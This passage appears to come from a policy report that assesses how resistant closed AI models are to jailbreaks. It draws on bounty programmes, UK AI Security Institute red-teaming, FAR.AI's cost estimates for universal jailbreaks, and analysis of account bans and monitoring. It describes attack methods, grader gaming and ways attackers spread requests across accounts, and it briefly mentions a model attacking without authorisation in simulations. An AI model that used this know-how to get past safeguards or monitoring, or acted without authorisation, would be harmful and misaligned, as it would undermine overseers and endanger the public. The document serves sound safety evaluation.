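The pay is modest for skilled work. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first programme, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours, and the public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Finding a universal method offered the best chance of a large reward, but most entrants found none. Nobody has published a reliable price for a working jailbreak among criminals, but OpenAI's payout scale suggests that a flaw can be worth more than $50,000. The company pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical security findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

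Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks, since their programme paid once an answer had half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic later raised the maximum, shifted money towards methods that worked on more questions, and added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters of that detail.

Bounty entrants also differ from a determined group, which can pool its work for months and build its own tools. The experts who broke the third classifier design had such tools. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in about two days of testing, which the bounty entrants had not managed.

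Bounty results may overstate or understate what an attacker could do in a real project. As Anthropic pointed out about its public challenge, an attacker working on a weapon has no grader to report which answers were good. Entrants in the first programme also learned how to get passing grades, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough items on the checklist, so some passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest. But preset questions in a chat window do not test long tasks with software tools, where an attacker might find other weaknesses.

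The sponsor usually chooses the questions, the pass mark and the winners. All four successful entrants in the public challenge got detailed answers to every question, but only one had a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition. Under FAR.AI's lower threshold of 75%, some of the nine best reports in the first programme might have qualified as universal. The automatic grader, a version of Claude, refused to assess about 1% of submissions to the public challenge. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results.

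Sponsors also judge jailbreak claims made outside their bounties. Kovacs wrote that in June 2026 Anthropic rejected a researcher's report of a Fable 5 jailbreak, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general public information. Anthropic may be right, but outsiders have to rely on its reading of its own logs. It has published some findings unfavorable to itself, including the experts' success against the third design.

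Anthropic's main reply is that it never promised perfect resistance. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* predicted that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. The company says it aims to make such jailbreaks very expensive and to detect them quickly.

The bounties did not test the second half of that aim. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the public challenge so that entrants had a fixed target. On a live service, it could update them and investigate anyone who repeatedly triggered them. The 339 people who passed at least one question had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, or roughly 900 each. A company that monitored its accounts could easily spot a criminal who sent 900 requests about chemical weapons from one of them.

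## Has any closed model withstood expert testing?

Government testers have had more success than bounty entrants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the fullest record of these testers' attacks on closed models. In December 2025, it reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The institute's red-teamers usually work in partnership with the developer. They call a method universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* defines the term more broadly, as overriding safeguards across a range of request "categories". The narrower definition is safer to use, because the institute timed its attacks for biological requests separately from those for other requests. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then, but its studies also covered scientific knowledge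 and hacking ability, so it may have attacked the safeguards of fewer.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute also recorded progress in safeguards. Its 10-minute and seven-hour searches both concerned biological misuse, on two systems released six months apart. In the 10-minute search, an expert used a weakness that was already public, but in the seven-hour search, the testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The institute attributed such gains to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

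Two timings are a very small sample. If the two systems were equally hard to break and testers succeeded at random moments, as the rule of three assumes, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one comparison in 43. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the same assumption about random timing gives a 95% range for the true ratio of about 1 to about 1,600. Better evidence of a real difference is that a public method worked on the first system, while the second required a new one.

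Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Jailbreaking was often easier for requests outside biology, partly because developers design some monitoring models for only one kind of misuse. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block without obstructing legitimate users.

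Figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 fit this pattern. On deliberately difficult test sets, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology material and 80.6% of high-risk cyber material.

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with how often attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can help an attacker, because a strong model may understand a disguised request that a weaker monitoring model misses.

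OpenAI found a small decline of this kind from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Without the external monitors, GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe replies to 95.8% of the most severe biology requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 94.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused far fewer harmless biology requests, so the change partly benefited honest users.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that barely reduced models' abilities in Zhu and colleagues' tests. AISI said the attack generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the institute could still break the strongest safeguards of that time.

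That spring, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The public result therefore applies to an earlier configuration, and nobody outside OpenAI has shown whether the updates worked.

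The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the system. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported method, but the institute expected further red-teaming to turn up similar ones.

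OpenAI did not say how long each round took. If later rounds took longer, that would suggest the repairs were making the system harder to break in general. If every round took the same time, the repairs were probably stopping only the methods OpenAI already knew about.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. The company ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip.

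OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from that search on CyberGym, a set of tasks that require a model to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, close to the 83.6% it managed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10%, and after further changes it succeeded on none. The safeguards therefore stopped most of the harm this jailbreak could have done, but the final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied, and an attacker would look for another.

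### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 comes closest to an exception. Anthropic expected its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts and gave the institute the final launch version to test.

Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to agentic tasks, where the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026.

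In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that outside red-teaming organisations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks", although the institute had made progress towards one. Three days later, in its reply to the US government's export-control order, Anthropic no longer limited the claim to those tasks and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work. At the end of June, it again said that no universal jailbreak was known.

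Whether Fable 5 ends the institute's run of finding universal jailbreaks depends on the definition of "universal." Anthropic reserves the word for a jailbreak that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and its test tasks all required the model to act with software tools. The institute's 2025 definition requires a jailbreak to work across a range of malicious requests and produce answers about as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. A jailbreak for single questions might meet that definition, but the institute did not report how many requests this one unlocked or how accurate the answers were. Testers found a universal jailbreak within hours by a loose definition, but none by Anthropic's.

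The institute's results also differ from those of an unnamed Anthropic partner, which tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful cyber requests. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. However, experts developed a new jailbreak in a few hours.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it doesn't give the hours spent testing, the methods or the success rates.

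Fable 5 is unusually useful for comparing closed and open release because Anthropic also published results for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the safeguards. In one test, the model had to turn one of a set of known Firefox crashes into a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model, succeeded in 8.8%. The test left out some of Firefox's normal protections, so neither figure is a success rate against real users.

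Publishing the weights would have given anyone able to run the model roughly the higher rate, but the closed release kept people who could not get past the classifiers to roughly the lower one.

### Commissioned tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic had outside firms attack the safeguards of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, which was released in September 2026. For Fable 5, most of the firms attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. The results come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its card for Fable 5.1.

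| Safeguards tested | Tester | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier method | Exploited one Firefox flaw |
| Fable 5 | Trajectory Labs | About five days using Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Some single answers and limited progress as an agent, but no universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
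| Fable 5 | ALICE | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | An automated attacker asking 200 questions | Useful information on two, neither clearly harmful |

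The Boundary Point result is the most informative, because that technique had already produced universal jailbreaks against strong systems. Its failure over five days suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were harder to break than those of the earlier systems. But the firm that ran the test had adopted the technique, and may have used it less well than its inventors would have.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1 is weak evidence of robustness. By the rule of three, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one universal jailbreak per 25 hours. The red-teamer who broke one of Anthropic's earlier test systems needed 100 hours, so a system no stronger than that one could easily have passed this test.

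Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work and that in the other ten, the testers had asked only for defensive or educational material that its policy allows. Six of these ten sessions led to no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the most dangerous parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the testers gained little from Fable 5.1, but Anthropic did not report testing those models alone.

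In September, Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This assurance is narrower than the one it gave in June. On the company's draft scale, a critical jailbreak rates high on every measure, including how easily attackers can obtain it, so a universal jailbreak that one expert found after weeks of work and kept private might not qualify.

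### Does "every system" still hold?

AISI reported that it had jailbroken every system it had tested by the end of 2025. GPT-5.5 and the pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6 were also jailbroken. In its interim result for Fable 5, AISI had a jailbreak for single questions but had not reached a universal jailbreak for long tasks, so Fable 5 belongs on the list only if the single-question jailbreak counts.

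There is less public evidence about newer models. None of the posts that AISI's red team had listed by 23 November 2026 reports an attempt to jailbreak Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. One post is about GPT-6 Astra, but it covers attacks that the model carried out without authorisation in simulations. The lack of such reports doesn't show that the newer models resisted jailbreaks, since AISI has said that it mainly shared its results with governments and AI companies before its first public report. Anthropic did not report an institute test of Fable 5.1's safeguards either.

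Experts are therefore not known to have found a universal jailbreak for every closed model on sale at the end of 2026. The weaker claim that they can get some forbidden help from any of these models is much better supported. Anthropic itself wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

### What expert hours measure

GPT-5.5 withstood six hours of expert testing, but that figure excludes any time the testers had spent learning from earlier models. OpenAI says its private red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques over many launches. Someone attacking a model for the first time has to acquire that experience or use a method from someone who has it.

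The testers of GPT-5.6 also had information that criminals lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and they could see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker may see only that a request has failed. OpenAI provided this access to find weaknesses faster, so the reported hours probably understate the time an outsider would need. Nobody has published a test in which equally skilled teams attack the same system with and without such access, so the size of the difference is unknown.

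The hours are also less reassuring than they look because a government team tests many models and often has only a short time before each launch, whereas a criminal group can attack one model for months after its release. The institute described its Fable 5 results as interim, from a "compressed testing window", and it ran out of time before finishing.

For similar reasons, the hours are a poor way to rank models. The institute had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks for Fable 5, and it warned that the time taken did not measure the model's relative robustness and could not be directly compared with its other tests. The seven hours in 2025 were for biology and the six hours for GPT-5.5 were for hacking, so they do not show that safeguards weakened in between.

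The time needed to jailbreak a model also doesn't show how useful its answers are. The comparison between 10 minutes and seven hours was based on how often a model complied with harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute cautioned that this does not measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have understood it. Inaccuracy is probably a smaller obstacle with the newest models, since the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to reduce its ability only slightly.

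These tests don't show whether a novice could have found the jailbreak or used the answers. The institute expected novices to be far slower, but none of the tests timed novices, the people a closed model's safeguards are most likely to stop.

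## How much money and skill does it take to jailbreak each closed model?

The UK AI Security Institute timed specialists who had inside information, but most would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the information. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to estimate what jailbreaking costs someone who relies on publicly known techniques. It ran the same cheap attacks against four companies' flagship closed models and calculated the cost of each working jailbreak.

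### What FAR.AI tested

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They adapted most of them, because providers tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. All 1,500 attacks were static, meaning that nobody changed them in response to a model's replies.

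The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions whose answers have hardly any innocent use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. To reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, an attack had to get useful answers to at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests. Each domain had only 36 requests of each kind, so no attack could pass on one kind alone.

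Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team screened the attacks in three rounds:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and went on if it succeeded on four.
2. The survivors faced 24 different requests per domain and again had to succeed on half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 and had to reach 75%.

The first round loses few good attacks. An attack that works 75% of the time would fail it only about 3% of the time.

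Three automated checks scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful detail. Team members labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the checks wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. An attack that worked on 90% of requests could therefore score about 69% and fall below the study's threshold, so the study probably undercounts jailbreaks of the weaker models. The missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for the strongest models, because the human labellers ultimately found no real jailbreaks in 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

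| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Even the two weaker models resisted universal jailbreaks in biology. None of the 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in that domain, although ten of the expert's attacks had been against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, therefore wrongly suggests that $58 bought harmful help from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that worked in at least one domain.

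The strength in biology seems to come partly from automated blocking. When the team sent its requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro without a jailbreak, Google's service rejected at least 97% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the hacking requests. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that developers started with biology and that safeguards take about a year to refine. He also thought the line between harmless and dangerous questions was clearer in biology than in chemistry.

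### From a success rate to a price

FAR.AI calculated the prices in the table by dividing what it had spent testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it had found. For Grok 4.5, it spent about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the 1,000 random attacks, and 63 of them worked. An attacker trying them at random would therefore need about 16 on average, which would cost roughly $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would need about 56 attacks at $5 each, or $278.

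An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, though, and does need to know that the one they have is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a thrifty attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. A test of that length can usually tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The expected price is

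*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × *n* × *d*

where *c* is the cost of one request, *s* is the share of attacks that pass the first eight requests, *n* is the average number of attacks the attacker tries before one passes both tests, and *d* is a correction for near-duplicates. The correction raises the price when most of the working attacks are variants of one idea, because an attacker who misses that idea misses all of them.

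Suppose a request costs five cents, a fifth of attacks pass the first test and one attack in 16 passes both. Each attack then takes 27 requests on average and costs $1.35, so 16 attacks cost about $22. If the working attacks overlap so much that *d* is 5, the price rises to $108. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the study's figures for Grok 4.5, which run from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for hacking. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro run from $307 to $581. Both ranges leave out biology. An attacker who skips the eight-request test pays about five to eleven times as much.

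The estimated price depends a good deal on the method. FAR.AI's launch post uses the simple division and puts the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for hacking at $24, while the thrifty attacker pays $206. The ranking changes less. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

No attack jailbroke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost can't be divided by the number of jailbreaks. The team instead used the rule of three, which puts an upper limit of about three in 1,000 on the true success rate after 1,000 failures. At that rate, an attacker would need about 333 attacks to find a jailbreak, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200. This is a lower bound because the true success rate may be much lower. If none of the 100 million combinations works, this method would fail however much an attacker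 spent.

The $14,200 figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched and is a poor measure of the individual models. It is the same in all 12 pairings of model and domain where random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it gives no basis for ranking Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also the same for the thrifty attacker, who runs the first test, as for one who skips it, although that test made every other price much lower. The real minimum for a thrifty attacker may therefore be well below $14,200.

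### What one expert added

The red-teamer's choices raised the share of attacks that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 (12-fold) and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro (26-fold). Someone with the red-teamer's judgement would need one or two attempts to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and two or three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 16 and 56 for random search.

The expert's attacks nearly always did best in the same domains as the random attacks, and the expert did not discover new kinds of weakness. But the expert knew which components to include, and the resulting jailbreaks worked in three or more domains more often than the random ones did. Gleave's explanation is that people are still better than an automated search at recognising patterns that will carry over to other requests.

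Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective jailbreaking techniques "aren't technical at all", and other people can learn them. He cited research at Cambridge which found that the jihadist group Boko Haram had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells had trained one another to jailbreak the models. Because members can teach each other, a group like that needs only one or two people with a talent for jailbreaking.

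Against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's 500 attacks all failed, as did the 1,000 random ones. Zero successes in 500 tries puts the expert's success rate at no more than about 0.6%. If expertise raises the success rate 12-fold against these models, as it did against weaker ones, random attacks would succeed at most one time in 2,000. That limit is six times lower than the one behind the $14,200 figure, so the expert's failures would be stronger evidence than the random ones. Nobody knows whether expertise helps as much against these models, since no static attack worked on either.

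### The Minimal Standard

A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the results, if no known or easily found attack of the kinds in the study can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Timm and colleagues say the developers could fix the failures with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. They recommend that developers add independent checks on requests, replies and the model's reasoning.

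A shared pass mark is useful because developers disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported a severe universal jailbreak to one developer, it was told that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another developer treated the same kind of finding as its top priority. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

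Passing is a low bar, as FAR.AI stresses. A developer could also train its classifiers on the 67 components and pass without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks over time, which would limit this strategy.

The models in the July results now have successors, so Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a better guide to the models of late 2026. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 34 attempts to get one forbidden biology answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 16 from Gemini 4 Neon. These are one-off successes, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks. They do suggest that Google's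 newest models are no longer as far behind OpenAI's as Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

Gray Swan's public contest that month also suggests that jailbreaking skill is uneven. The 4,508 participants attacked 26 models, and 1,179 of them succeeded at least once, averaging 133 successes each. Nearly three-quarters never succeeded, although some of them may have barely tried.

### Why government experts succeeded where FAR.AI failed

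FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had broken earlier versions of both.

Most of the difference probably comes from adaptation. An expert reads a refusal, changes the attack and tries again, and FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks of this kind. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives some idea of their effect by comparing single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 closed models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted single messages best, but the longer attacks raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5. Three of Amazon's models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages.

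The two teams' tests also differed. FAR.AI tested the released version of GPT-5.6, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that the institute reported. FAR.AI sent its requests through the ordinary paid service and scored written answers. It could not see the monitors, as the institute could, and did not run the institute's long hacking tasks.

The results are compatible if FAR.AI's price applies to people who can run a tool but cannot adapt an attack, and the institute's hours apply to people who can. An expert could spend less than $14,200. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, the institute's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. But Gleave says a determined expert now needs weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and three 40-hour weeks at the same wage would cost $24,000. Many criminals could afford either sum, but they would probably have more trouble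 finding someone who can do the work.

Gleave believed for a decade that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders can win on the narrower problem of stopping models from giving detailed harmful help over many turns, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without triggering any monitor.

FAR.AI's prices also understate the cost of an attack because they cover only the fees for using the model. They assume that the attacker already has the software that FAR.AI's staff built, and that the provider never closes the attacker's account. Someone who copied the first round of FAR.AI's search would send about 640 harmful requests to Grok 4.5 (16 attacks with 40 requests each) and about 2,200 to Gemini 3.1 Pro before finding a universal jailbreak.

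The study also did not check whether the answers were correct. Its automated checks looked for the right kind of detail, so a reply full of confident mistakes could pass. Timm and colleagues expect this to matter little because the jailbreak tax is small for the most capable models, but that is less reassuring for a novice who cannot check the answers.

Finally, the prices are for finding a jailbreak, not for using one that somebody else has found. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale in November 2026 that is similar to Anthropic's draft. Both scales include how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which matters most for people who could not have found one themselves.

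### Four attackers, three kinds of release

Choosing between closed and open release requires comparing how different attackers, such as these four, would fare against the same model under each. A curious novice spends an evening and no money, asks directly, and perhaps tries a trick from the internet. A determined amateur has weeks of spare time and a few hundred dollars but no training. A skilled criminal group has several capable people and tens of thousands of dollars. A state has specialists, its own hardware and practically unlimited time.

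The table draws on tests of different models. "Evidence" means a test or documented case supports the entry fairly directly, and "judgement" means the entry is an inference.

| Attacker | Strongly guarded closed model | Weakly guarded closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | Almost nothing (evidence) | Little by asking directly (evidence), much more with a posted jailbreak (judgement) | Most of what they ask for, through a posted jailbreak or an altered copy (evidence) |
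| Determined amateur | An occasional answer (evidence), but probably no universal jailbreak (judgement) | A universal jailbreak for a few hundred dollars with a ready-made tool (evidence), more slowly without one (judgement) | Most of what they ask for (evidence) |
| Skilled criminal group | A universal jailbreak after days or weeks, until the provider patches it (judgement) | A universal jailbreak within a few attempts (evidence) | A private copy without safeguards for a few thousand dollars (evidence) |
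| State | Probably a universal jailbreak, at a cost it would hardly notice (judgement) | A universal jailbreak almost at once (judgement) | A private copy, trained further for its own purposes (judgement) |

The novice's entries come from a part of FAR.AI's study that used no jailbreaks. The team sent each model each of the 360 requests ten times and counted a request as answered if any reply complied. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and even Grok 4.5, which is weakly guarded, answered only 15.

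Refusing direct requests is a poor sign that a model will resist jailbreaks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. With the same simple bypass used for every request, it complied with up to 99.4%. A novice who came across such a method would move from the first row of the table to near the third.

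With open weights, novices start in that position. In May 2026, FAR.AI got past the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time with methods that need little skill, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). One method was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, which worked unchanged. Gleave said FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

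The entry for the determined amateur and the strongly guarded model is based on the bounties, where volunteers found one-off jailbreaks of Fable 5's safeguards but no universal one. It is still partly a judgement, because an amateur with months to spare might do better than a volunteer in a short contest, or an expert might give them a working method.

The least certain entry is the criminal group's chance of jailbreaking a strongly guarded model. The government experts who succeeded had help from the developer, which criminals lack, but criminals have more time. Gleave expects working jailbreaks of the best models to become valuable secrets, like software flaws that only their finder knows about. A group with the right contacts could then buy one, so its own skill would matter less.

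The state's row matters least to the choice between closed and open release, because a state that fails to jailbreak a model can try to steal its weights or train its own.

For a strongly guarded model, closing the weights makes the largest difference to novices and determined amateurs. Determined amateurs are also the clearest counterexample to the claim that closed safeguards stop only people who are not serious, because they may fully intend to cause harm and be willing to work at it for weeks, yet still fail for lack of skill.

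The claim is much closer to the truth for a weakly guarded model. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost FAR.AI $58, while Anthropic estimates that a practised team would spend $1,200 to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. Anyone with a suitable tool could therefore get past the closed model's safeguards for less than it would cost them to strip the open one themselves. They would get less for the money, because the stripped copy works in every domain, can be shared and stays out of the developer's reach.

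## What do account bans and monitoring add?

The provider of a closed model can read usage logs and ban accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither when someone runs a copy with the safeguards removed. How much logs and bans protect the public depends on how quickly the provider notices misuse and how easily banned users can return.

### From a flag to a ban

An investigation usually starts when an automated check flags an exchange or an account as suspicious. Staff then read the stored conversations and decide whether the user broke the rules. At OpenAI they also decide whether to tell the police, according to a letter to Canada's minister for AI in which O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described one such review.

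Investigators also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes how staff traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. The sites shared the same hosting. When many suspicious accounts appear at once, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind them instead of closing them one by one.

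Some leads on misuse come from outside the company. Researchers who follow the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, tipped Anthropic off about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own checks had apparently missed the account.

Once staff confirm misuse, they ban the accounts, use the case to improve automated checks, and may share what they know with governments, other companies and victims. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. It has also reportedly agreed to notify the US government of malicious activity (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*).

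### Counting lost accounts

An attacker whose requests succeed 4.4% of the time needs about 455 attempts to get 20 answers, and the provider blocks about 435 of them. If 1% of blocked attempts led to a ban, the attacker would lose about four accounts and have only a 2% chance of getting all 20 answers with the first one.

Four accounts are a minor expense for a criminal who buys them in bulk. But the first ban may end the project for someone who signed up under their own name, and the provider can give that name to the police.

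A large automated search would lose far more accounts. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found that such a search could beat leading classifiers for a few hundred dollars in fees, but needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries. They used accounts that were exempt from bans, and expected repeated flags to get ordinary accounts closed. If the classifiers blocked half of the queries and 1% of blocked queries led to a ban, the searcher would lose 3,300 to 4,000 accounts. At a hypothetical price of one dollar each, replacing them would cost at least ten times as much as the fees.

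The table shows how the number of lost accounts changes with the ban rate, which is an assumption in every column.

| What the attacker does | Blocked requests | Accounts lost if 0.1% of blocks lead to a ban | If 1% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 20 answers with a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time | 7 | Almost none | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Gets 20 answers with requests that work 4.4% of the time | 435 | 0.4 | 4 | 44 |
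| Runs a search of 660,000 queries, half of them blocked | 330,000 | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |

Bans hinder the search for a jailbreak much more than the use of one. An attacker who already has a universal jailbreak, perhaps from someone else, sets off few flags. The provider then has to catch the attacker another way, such as by running a better classifier over the stored logs.

The example treats each blocked request as a separate 1% risk, but providers also look at patterns across requests. If the attacker spread the 435 blocked requests evenly over 25 accounts, each account would have about 17, as many as a toxicologist might get in a busy month. A provider that linked the accounts would see one person working on a weapons project.

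Providers can't simply ban people more readily, because more honest customers would lose their accounts. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an honest customer who has 10,000 exchanges a year gets about five mistaken blocks. If 1% of blocks led to a ban, about 5% of such customers would lose their accounts every year. A chemist with the same number of exchanges, 5% of them blocked, would get 500 blocks a year and almost certainly lose the account. Human review avoids many of these mistakes, but it takes time.

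### Misuse that providers caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group it links to the Chinese state using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

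Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how late it was discovered. By the time Anthropic found it, the group had already stolen data and had apparently passed its access on to other teams, and banning Claude accounts could not undo that. But if the group had run an equally capable model on its own servers, the victims would have depended entirely on their own defences to notice the attack.

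In the cases from 2026, the harm done before the ban varied a great deal.

| Who misused Claude | Known length of misuse | Harm by the time of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | A month on stolen access keys | Broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, among other breaches |
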